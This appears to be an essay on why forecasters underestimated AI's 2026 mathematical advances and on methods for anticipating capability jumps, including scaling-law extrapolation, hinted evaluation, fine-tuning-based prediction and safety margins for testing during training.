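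A few people did better. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet $200 at even odds that somebody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and won. In July 2026, a Twitter user called Myk wrote that it would fall on 21 November, the day independent groups confirmed the proof. But Myk also predicted in the same post that Gödel's theorem would fall the following February, so the November date was probably a lucky guess.

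### What a 10% forecast costs

Forecasters usually measure their errors with the Brier score, which researchers also use to grade language models' multiple-choice answers:

error = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability a forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gave a 10% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem gets a squared error of (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it happens, and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it does not. The score is the average of these errors over many questions. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

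Because the errors are squared, forecasters score best on average when they state the probability they believe. If the true chance is 10%, a forecaster who says 10% can expect an average squared error of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Saying 0% would raise that to 0.10, and saying 50% would raise it to 0.25.

The Brier score hardly distinguishes between degrees of misplaced certainty. Before the Riemann proof, someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window. Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Its Brier score was 0.999, while a forecaster who said 1% would have scored 0.980. The logarithmic score, −ln p, where p is the probability given to what happened, separates them better, at 7.6 and 4.6. Language models get the same penalty during pretraining when they give the true next token a low probability.

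The LEAP panel's question depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs both date from autumn 2026, so Clay cannot recognise either by the end of 2027. The panel's median forecast of 10% may therefore never receive the squared error of 0.81 that a yes would give it. Mayland had read the rules and answered 2% for that date, which gives a squared error of 0.0004 if the answer is no. The median of 10% suggests that many others had not read them.

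By 2030 the rules should matter less. If Clay accepts one of the proofs, Mayland's 40% will cost him 0.36 and the panel's 20% will cost it 0.64. But even that is not settled. Clay's president, Martin Bridson, said that the institute had not decided about the prize, whose rules predate AI, according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

The question's detailed conditions also partly excuse the panel's forecast, since a forecaster might have expected AI to produce a proof but doubted that the documentation requirements would be met.

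### One miss and a run of misses

A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, about 10% of the events they give a 10% chance happen. If one such event happens, that does not show that the forecaster is badly calibrated, because checking calibration takes many forecasts. For instance, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers five areas, and in each it gives AI an 80% chance of managing an easier task and a 20% chance of managing a harder one. If these forecasts are calibrated, we should expect AI to manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones.

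The four results from the 2022 tournament look far more damning than a single miss. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives:

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 1 in 32,000

For the experts, the same calculation gives about 1 in 500. But multiplying the probabilities is only correct if the events are independent, and these were not. Suppose there was a 10% chance that AI would progress quickly and produce all four results, and a 90% chance that it would progress slowly and produce none. Each result then has a 10% chance, and so do all four together, so four misses are no stronger evidence against the forecasters than one.

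Misses spread over several years are stronger evidence of bias, because forecasters can learn between them. Superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH in 2021 and again in 2022, and by 2025 their successors on the LEAP panel were underestimating progress on FrontierMath. If median forecasts were unbiased, results would exceed them about half the time, and five independent results in a row would do so about 3% of the time. The actual record is somewhat weaker evidence than that, because the forecasters shared information and people remember dramatic misses better than dull successes. It still suggests fairly clearly that forecasters tend to underestimate progress in AI mathematics.

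### Forecasts that were right, or too fast

The best-known success is a survey of forecasts for 2025. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reports that 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI helped score their forecasts.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
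| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking exercises | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

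The FrontierMath forecast was almost exact, partly because OpenAI announced o3's score of 24% while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that this score was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. The accurate overall median therefore depended on those who answered afterwards. They still deserve some credit, because a score of 24% did not by itself imply 40% by the end of 2025.

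These respondents were atypical, since AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. That half predicted 2025 no more accurately than the others did. Epoch AI suggests this is because people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree completely about whether the scores matter.

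Older surveys were sometimes accurate too. In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judges the overall result "just right". Planned Obsolescence adds that the researchers overestimated progress in game-playing and robotics and underestimated progress in language. A second round in mid-2022 was less accurate. Respondents thought AI was years away from writing a school history essay, but it could do so within months.

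Forecasters can also overestimate progress, as participants in the 2022 tournament did with climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend. Combined forecasts were considerably more accurate, but even they did not clearly beat extending the trend.

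Overconfidence, unlike pessimism, seems to affect all sides. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) describes asking his readers in late 2024 for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI. On a question about competitive programming, many of the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right, whatever happened. He found overconfidence both among readers who expected AI to transform everything soon and among those who thought it was a fad.

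### Why the mathematics forecasts were too slow

Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. He suggests that someone who expected those leaders' six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

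Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025. He predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted, but it had reached 94% by September. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) quotes the experts' median forecasts as 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, a forecast he now calls "woefully off".

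Todd blames part of the error on the change of pace in 2024. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old pace and the new one. The Epoch Capabilities Index illustrates how this added to the error. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Fifteen months later, the score would have been 160 at the old pace of 8 points a year, or about 169 at the new pace of 15. The midpoint is just over 164, but the record in November 2026 was 174. Choosing the midpoint accounts for slightly less than half of the ten-point error. The rest comes from progress beyond even the faster trend, a possibility he says he also underrated.

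Forecasting a pace between the older and newer trends was defensible, since unusually fast growth often slows down. The 2022 tournament gives no reason to think that guessing at changes of pace works better than extending a trend, but it is hard to choose which trend to extend when the newer one is only a few months old.

Todd's second mistake was to treat equal percentage-point gains as equal progress. He had not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, those steps are 0.71 and 0.81, whereas going from 10% to 12% is only 0.20. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 10% in a year. Adding eight points a year gives forecasts of 18% and 26% for the next two years, while adding the same log-odds each year gives 38% and 77%.

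Todd also expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Mayland expected the same, and AI's poor ideas about open problems in early 2026 seemed to support this view. The gap existed, but AI crossed it in months rather than decades. By the time GPT-6 Astra had nearly reached the top score on FrontierMath's hardest tier, OpenAI's agents were solving Navier–Stokes.

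Low estimates of spending may explain some of the earlier misses, since forecasters who expect developers to spend less will also expect weaker models. Participants in the 2022 tournament thought the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost between $100 million and $180 million. A Planned Obsolescence post predicted that the figure would pass $1 billion by 2025. A reader of that post points out that the tournament's experts started with much higher estimates and lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters.

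Forecasters continued to underestimate AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought absurdly fast, had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year. Overall, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in that scenario. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high. Most forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output yet.

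### What forecasters expect now

The most careful long-range forecasts come from LEAP's survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel estimated when *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) would exist, defined as a commercially available system that:

- outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job
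- costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

The 50% chance by 2050 applies only if it happens at all, which has an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. The same figures imply a chance of somewhat less than 20% within the next ten years. These calculations are rough, because the medians for different questions may come from different people.

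The panel still expects AI to have very large effects by 2040. The experts gave a 35% chance that its impact will be comparable to that of electricity, a 24% chance that it will be comparable to that of agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will be comparable to that of the arrival of humans.

The dates AI researchers give depend heavily on the question. In the December 2024 survey, their median date was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for the automation of every occupation. Some of that gap might reflect a belief that companies will adopt AI slowly, but AI Impacts does not know why it is so large. The 2042 date is eight years earlier than the LEAP experts' date for AGI, even though LEAP's milestone leaves out physical work and should be easier to reach.

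People who study AI progress closely often expect it to be faster. Half of AI Digest's respondents expected machines to beat people at everything by 2030. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), two of the project's researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their forecast dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier again.

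In the week of the Riemann proof, the probability on prediction markets that somebody would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Zvi thinks the jump was an overreaction, at least for the next few weeks, but that 5% had been too low.

### How much weight do these dates deserve?

LEAP's panel finished answering on 11 May 2026, nine days before OpenAI announced the unit distance result, so its members had not yet seen AI solve any famous open problem. Their medians of 2050 and 2047 are the best available summary of expert opinion in the spring of 2026, but they are already out of date because they don't take that result into account.

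Another reason to discount such dates is that they have steadily moved earlier. Between 2016 and 2024, AI researchers' median estimate of when machines will be able to do everything moved from 2061 to 2059, then 2047, then 2042. The time remaining fell from 45 years to 18. A forecaster who expects to say either 20% or 40% tomorrow, with equal likelihood, should say 30% today. Someone who expects next year's estimate to be earlier should move this year's estimate earlier too. Yudkowsky made this point about the Riemann hypothesis in December 2024, when he told people to imagine hearing that an AI had proved it and to react straight away.

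Each round of that survey had different respondents, though, and long-range forecasts have not always moved earlier. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a median of between 2040 and 2050 for high-level machine intelligence, from a poll they first described in 2014. After more than a decade of rapid progress, LEAP's experts give roughly the same date for a similar milestone.

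Survey results also depend on who responds and how analysts process the answers. People who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to enter the field or answer a survey about it, while researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented in AI Impacts' sample because they now publish less. Analysts also have to fit a curve to each person's few answers and then decide how to combine the curves (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

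Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that 23% of the panel would choose a scenario of rapid progress by 2030 as closest to reality. *Introducing LEAP* first misreported this figure as the experts' probability of that scenario, and the institute corrected the report after a reader complained.

A good short-term record is not enough to decide whom to believe either. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions barely correlated with their views about risks later in the century. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI programs now forecast ordinary questions at least as well as the best humans. Nobody has shown that this extends to unusual questions, and Claude's 0.05% forecast for the Riemann hypothesis is a reason for caution, because Claude missed the most useful clue, which was that somebody had a reason to ask.

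How much to correct a forecast should depend on the milestone. For tasks that a computer can check, forecasters have so often predicted dates that were too late that their medians are better treated as late estimates than as central ones. AGI as LEAP defines it also requires competence in every kind of office job, including much work that is hard to check. For AGI, the forecasting record is a weaker reason to move the date earlier, but it does justify a wider range. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarises the views of an international panel that expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the pace continues.

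One of LEAP's forecasts already looks slow. The panel predicted the length of software task that AI could complete 80% of the time, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, but on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The experts' median date for reaching eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. If this measure doubles every 129 days, as METR's 50% time horizon has recently done, it would have passed eight hours around the end of October 2026. Todd forecast slower growth, to six hours by the end of the year, and in late October he thought his forecast was on track.

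## How can the next discontinuity be anticipated?

The forecasters who underestimated AI mathematics mostly had to rely on judgement and past scores. AI developers can also train a series of small models and use them to predict what a larger one will be able to do. This works best when the small models can already do a little of the task. A discontinuity is most likely to be a surprise when they can't do it at all, so much recent research tries to get useful information out of models that fail.

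### From compute to loss to score

The standard method predicts a model's loss from its size and training data, then predicts its test score from the loss. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, to predict the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion. They fitted this curve to the loss:

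L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the lowest loss that any model could reach. The loss here measures how surprising the model finds the correct answers to a test. An S-shaped curve then turns it into a score:

score = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

L₀ is the loss at the middle of the rise, k sets the steepness, a is the height of the rise, and b is the score from guessing. Training the small models took 1% of the compute used to train the two large ones. On four of eight multiple-choice tests, the predictions for both large models were within 2 percentage points of the true scores. On a set of difficult school science questions, they were off by about 17% of the true score.

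Predictions of the loss have since become very accurate. *Meta Models* (2026) describes a machine-learning system that used 81 small training runs to predict the loss of seven larger ones, including one with 333 times the compute of the largest of the 81. Its average error was 0.009 nats, compared with 0.149 for an ordinary formula of the kind above. An error of 0.149 would be serious, because OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about that much between GPT-4 and the model behind its recent mathematics, although on different text.

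Small models are also harder to train well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried different training settings for models with as few as 4 million parameters. They found no pattern in the loss when they tried four combinations of settings at each size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate curve.

The link between loss and score is less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores jumped, fell, both rose and fell, or showed no clear trend. On one common-sense test, scores followed a clean curve in one research group's experiments and an irregular one in another's.

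Errors in the predicted loss also carry over into the predicted score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, therefore left out the loss and fitted the score Q directly to compute C:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Krajewski and colleagues predicted test scores for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those used for fitting. Their average error was 2% of the true score when they predicted scores directly from compute, and more than 6% when they predicted the loss first and then the score from the loss. Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with errors of more than 30 points when they predicted scores directly, so the choice of curve evidently matters a lot. Krajewski and colleagues also left out any model that scored less than 5 points above guessing. They found that predictions become reliable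 only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from test to test, and by then the ability has already begun to appear.

### Why near-zero scores give so little warning

Imagine a model that gets 1 of 200 questions right. A forecaster tests a second model, trained with ten times the compute, and fits an S-shaped curve through the two scores. The forecast for a third model, with a hundred times the compute of the second, depends almost entirely on a few questions:

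| Second model's correct answers | Forecast for the third model |
|---|---|
| 1 of 200 | 0.5% |
| 2 of 200 | 4% |
| 4 of 200 | 25% |
| 6 of 200 | 54% |

Chance alone could produce most of these results. If the second model's true success rate is 1%, it will get at most one question right about 40% of the time, and four or more about 14% of the time.

This happens with real models too. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted such a curve to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models' scores on AIME competition problems. The curve predicted a score close to 100% for the largest model, which scored 12%.

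One solution is to measure the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that this probability remains informative on arithmetic and programming tests even when hardly any answers are right. But Du and colleagues found exam questions on which even this measure stayed flat until the loss fell to a threshold.

Van Adrichem and colleagues instead made the test easier by giving models part of a worked solution. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, the models in one series scored close to zero until they had used about 10²² operations in training. With half the words of the solution visible, models with roughly a thousand times less compute scored above 7%. More help had much the same effect as a larger model, which suggests a simple relation:

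log-odds of success = β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃

Here C is training compute, H is the amount of help, and the βs are constants. The full version also allows for guessing and for a maximum score below 100%. The researchers fitted the equation to the small models' scores at every level of help, then set H to zero to predict a larger model's score without help. This reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3 across several model families and three tests.

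The longest-range forecast relied on a stronger model, which had the full solution and influenced each word the small model wrote. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, this method predicted the 25.9% score of a model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 points. An ordinary curve gave a prediction 13 points too low. The method's accuracy depended on training most of the small models three times and averaging the results. With only one training run at each size, the average error across all the forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

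Hints are probably the best method yet for anticipating an ability that small models seem to lack. But they require a correct solution to each problem, so they can't be used on open problems.

### Putting many models on common scales

Outsiders usually can't train a series of models, but they can test models that others have trained. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collected the test scores of 77 base models from 21 families. Three combinations of scores accounted for about 97% of the differences between models. One of these, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%.

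Their method treats each model as having a position S on these few scales:

S = θ log C + ν

log-odds of success on a new task = βS + α

The constants θ and ν differ between families, because some developers get more ability from the same compute. All families share β and α, so a forecaster can fit them to dozens of models instead of the three to five in a typical family. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses a related approach with a single scale.

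Ruan and colleagues predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from its scores on simpler tests, using a curve fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5. They also predicted several supposedly emergent abilities from small models, and published their fitted curves in advance so that people could check them against later models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that the method predicts better than earlier ones that used compute or model size. But inferring one ability of an existing model from its others is easier than predicting the abilities of a model that nobody has trained.

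In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used release dates to forecast model scores. They tested six methods on past data for 38 models. Predicting scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Predicting general ability from the date, and then the score from general ability, reduced the error to 8.2 points. For their forecasts of future scores, they measured general ability by how often people preferred a model's answers to another's, because those ratings were available for nearly all leading models.

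Forecasts for January 2026, published in February 2025, can be checked against AI Digest's survey, which recorded the best scores at the end of 2025.

| Test | Forecast with simple software | Forecast with the best available software | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The forecast for software repairs was 6 points too high and the one for hacking was 16 points too low. The RE-Bench forecast also looks too low, although it assumed simpler software than the best developers used. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they had not allowed for models that use more compute while answering. A forecaster using this method would probably miss the start of any new training technique for the same reason.

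Most later work solves related but different problems. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) presents a better way to estimate missing scores in a table of 84 models and 133 tests, but recommends the 2024 approach for predicting a model much stronger than any in the table. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the upper limit of what models achieve after post-training and checks how stable that limit is over time. An upper limit is closer to what a safety team needs, because the best model in a group is likely to be the dangerous one.

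### Training a weak model on the task

Extra training on examples of a task, called *fine-tuning*, can bring out an ability earlier than it would otherwise appear. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this to predict when models would begin to succeed without it. They described each ability with a flat line followed by a rise:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

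L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, A is how steeply the score rises, and E is the loss at which the ability appears. With more examples, weaker models showed the ability, so E increased. The researchers fitted a curve to this increase and extended it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

Researchers used snapshots of a model with 3 billion parameters to predict the loss at which larger models would start to succeed on four tests. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats of the true value, but an error of that size can still leave the date uncertain. If OpenAI's log-perplexity is any guide, a fall of 0.1 took more than four years at the pace before February 2026, but takes less than eight months at the pace since.

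On MMLU, the method predicted the leap from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the leap required. The margin was 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only about twice on the other two tests. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, the warnings would come 8 to 19 months ahead, though better data and algorithms would shorten that time. For comparison, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's score on a programming test from models with as little as a thousandth of its compute, but those models could already solve some of the problems.

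Snell and colleagues also tried a harder programming test, on which the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would need about 325 billion parameters to start succeeding, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no model that large to test the prediction. They suspect that fine-tuning will work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

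### Counting rare successes

A model may do something once in ten thousand attempts before it can do it reliably. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such rare events to predict whether a chatbot that behaves safely in a small test will do something harmful once the public starts using it. For each request in a test, such as one for instructions to make a dangerous chemical, they estimated the probability p of a harmful answer. The highest probability among n requests followed a regular pattern:

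−ln p = c × n^(−b)

For example, if the highest probability is 0.01% among 100 requests and 0.25% among 1,000, the formula predicts about 2% among 10,000 and 8% among 100,000. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the result for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemicals and biological substances were within a factor of ten of the actual result.

They made predictions only for more use of the same model, and they assumed that later requests would resemble earlier ones. To predict a new model's abilities, a developer would have to measure success rates on the same problems across successive models. Krajewski and colleagues did this for a programming test, using a formula that includes both training compute and the number of attempts. The formula's average error was 2.8 percentage points on larger models and more attempts than they had used to fit it.

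Looking for rare successes can be expensive. To have a 95% chance of seeing a success that happens once in 10,000 attempts, a developer needs about 30,000 attempts. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at a simulated cyberattack run by the UK's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model, so 30,000 would cost $90 million to $150 million. Wu and Hilton (2024) tested cheaper methods, though only on small models, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Searching for inputs that cause the rare output worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both worked better than random sampling.

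Rare successes can also be misleading about which model is better. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak models by their average score on Humanity's Last Exam, then by how many questions they got right at least once in 50 attempts. The two rankings had almost nothing in common. In their forecasting tests, hints worked better than repeated attempts.

### Allowing for a break in the trend

All these methods assume that future models will follow the pattern of past ones. If developers find a much better way to train models, a curve's predictions can be wrong however well it fitted the earlier data. For instance, Epoch AI fitted a broken line to past scores, adding a break only if the better fit justified the extra complexity. This method can therefore detect a break only after enough new models have departed from the old trend.

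A forecaster can allow for a future break by giving it a probability:

P(milestone) = P(no break) × P(milestone without a break) + P(break) × P(milestone after a break)

Suppose there is a 10% chance of reaching a milestone next year if the trend continues and a 60% chance if it breaks, and a 20% chance of a break. The forecast is then:

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20

That is twice the forecast from the trend alone, and 60% of it comes from a scenario that probably won't happen.

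The chance of a break is the hardest number to estimate. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which goes back to March 2022 in Epoch AI's analysis, has had one clear break since then, in 2024. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 might count as another. One or two breaks in less than five years suggest a chance of roughly 20% to 35% in any given year. With a 35% chance of a break, the forecast in the example rises to 27.5%. One or two events are too few for a precise estimate, but they are enough to show that the chance should not be treated as zero.

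Forecasters should combine the probabilities from the two scenarios rather than average their rates of progress. The record on the index was 174 in November 2026. A year later it would be 188 at the usual pace of 14 points a year, or 202 if the pace doubled immediately. With a 20% chance of doubling, the average is about 191. If forecasts within each scenario are typically off by 3 points, a forecast of 191 with that same margin of error implies about a one in a thousand chance of a score above 200. Combining the two scenarios gives a 15% chance, because a score above 200 is about 75% likely if the pace doubles.

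New evidence should change the estimated chance of a break. Suppose a warning sign appears in 60% of the years when a break is coming and in 15% of other years. If the sign appears, the chance of a break rises from 20% to 50%, and the chance of reaching the milestone rises from 20% to 35%. If it doesn't appear, the chance of reaching the milestone falls to 15%.

### Which signs came before the mathematics of 2026?

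The results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 provide a test of possible warning signs.

| Sign | What happened | Notice before 6 October |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's log-perplexity | Began to fall much faster in February | 7 to 8 months |
| Trials of open problems on an unreleased model | Produced the unit distance proof, announced on 20 May | 4½ months |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | Best score went from 31% in January (GPT-5.2 Pro) to 88% in June (Claude Fable 5) | About 4 months |
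| Mathematics preprints acknowledging AI | Rose from 4% in April to 25% in August | About 1 month |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Was about three months ahead of trend in early September | About 1 month |

Log-perplexity gave the earliest sign, but only people inside OpenAI could see it, and they could not have used it to predict advances in mathematics in particular. The general index was almost useless for predicting them. In June, when Claude Fable 5 had nearly solved the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its score on the index was still within half a point of the trend.

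The trials on open problems were the best sign because they measured the ability itself. OpenAI had been running them for more than a year, so it could also compare the successes with a long record of failures. The public could not make this comparison because OpenAI did not publish the failures.

Such a trial needs a long list of problems. The chance of at least one success depends on how often the model solves a problem:

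| Share of problems the model can solve | 68 problems | 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.7% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 7% | 98% |
| 1% | 50% | Almost 100% |
| 9% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |

If success on one problem doesn't affect the chance of success on another, Epoch AI's new set of 68 Erdős problems is probably too small to reveal an improvement from 0.01% to 0.1% in the chance of solving each problem, whereas a list as long as OpenAI's would probably reveal it. A shorter list could still help if the testers recorded how far each failed attempt got.

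Testing models with hints could give an earlier sign of a leap. When someone solves a famous problem, developers could give older models increasingly large parts of the proof and measure how much each one needs to finish it. If successive models need 90%, 70% and then 50% of the proof, the next one may need very little. The models would have to predate the proof, since newer ones might have learned it in training.

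A warning is useful only if people act on it. In July, two months after the unit distance proof, the Metaculus forecast still put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s.

### Preparing for a leap that nobody predicts

Some leaps will probably come without a usable warning, so developers also need precautions that work when forecasts fail. One is a *safety margin*, which means acting well before a model reaches the level at which it becomes dangerous, for example by being able to help someone make a biological weapon. The margin has to cover progress during the time it takes to prepare, as well as two sources of error:

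margin = fastest plausible pace × time to prepare + measurement error + gains from using the model better

If better safeguards take six months to build and progress is 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a developer needs a margin of 7 points to cover progress during that time. It also needs 3 points for uncertainty in the scores and 5 for what better use of a model might add, which brings the margin to 15. If the pace doubles to 28 points a year, as Anthropic's seems to have done, the margin has to be 22 points. With only 15, a developer could have as little as three months to build safeguards that take six.

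Better software can greatly improve a model's results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems on SWE-Bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' own simple software, but 62% with another team's. A developer that tests a model only with simple software may think the model is much further from a threshold than it is.

Wide margins cost money and delay useful models, so a developer must decide how much caution is worthwhile. A precaution that would fully prevent some harm is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Raising the forecast probability from 10% to 20% to allow for a discontinuity therefore doubles the amount worth spending.

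Developers can also test a model at fixed steps during training. On the least favourable of Snell's tests, fine-tuning gave a warning only 1.9 times ahead in compute. If a developer tests only when compute has quadrupled, an ability could go from undetectable to fully present between two tests. Testing each time compute increases by 50% would allow at least one test in between.

For a 90-day training run at constant speed, testing the model each time total compute grows by half means testing on about days 18, 27, 40, 60 and 90. The tests are closer together early on because 10 more days add half to the total compute on day 20 but only an eighth on day 80. Snell and colleagues found that models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well, even after fine-tuning, so testing one model at several points in its training should give much the same information as testing separately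 trained smaller models.

A snapshot may still make a model look weaker than it is, because developers normally shrink the adjustments towards the end of training, which improves the final model. One of the large models that Bhagia and colleagues wanted to predict had stopped training early, so they trained it on another 50 billion tokens with shrinking adjustments before testing it. A safety team could do the same with a copy of each snapshot while the main run continues.

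Tests have to continue during reinforcement learning, where compute is a poor guide to how often to run them. The small Qwen model that learned an invented programming language showed little change for hundreds of training steps, then went from almost no success to almost complete success. A developer could test the model after every set number of steps and pause training automatically if a score rises by more than a set amount between two consecutive tests, so that people can examine the model before it improves further.
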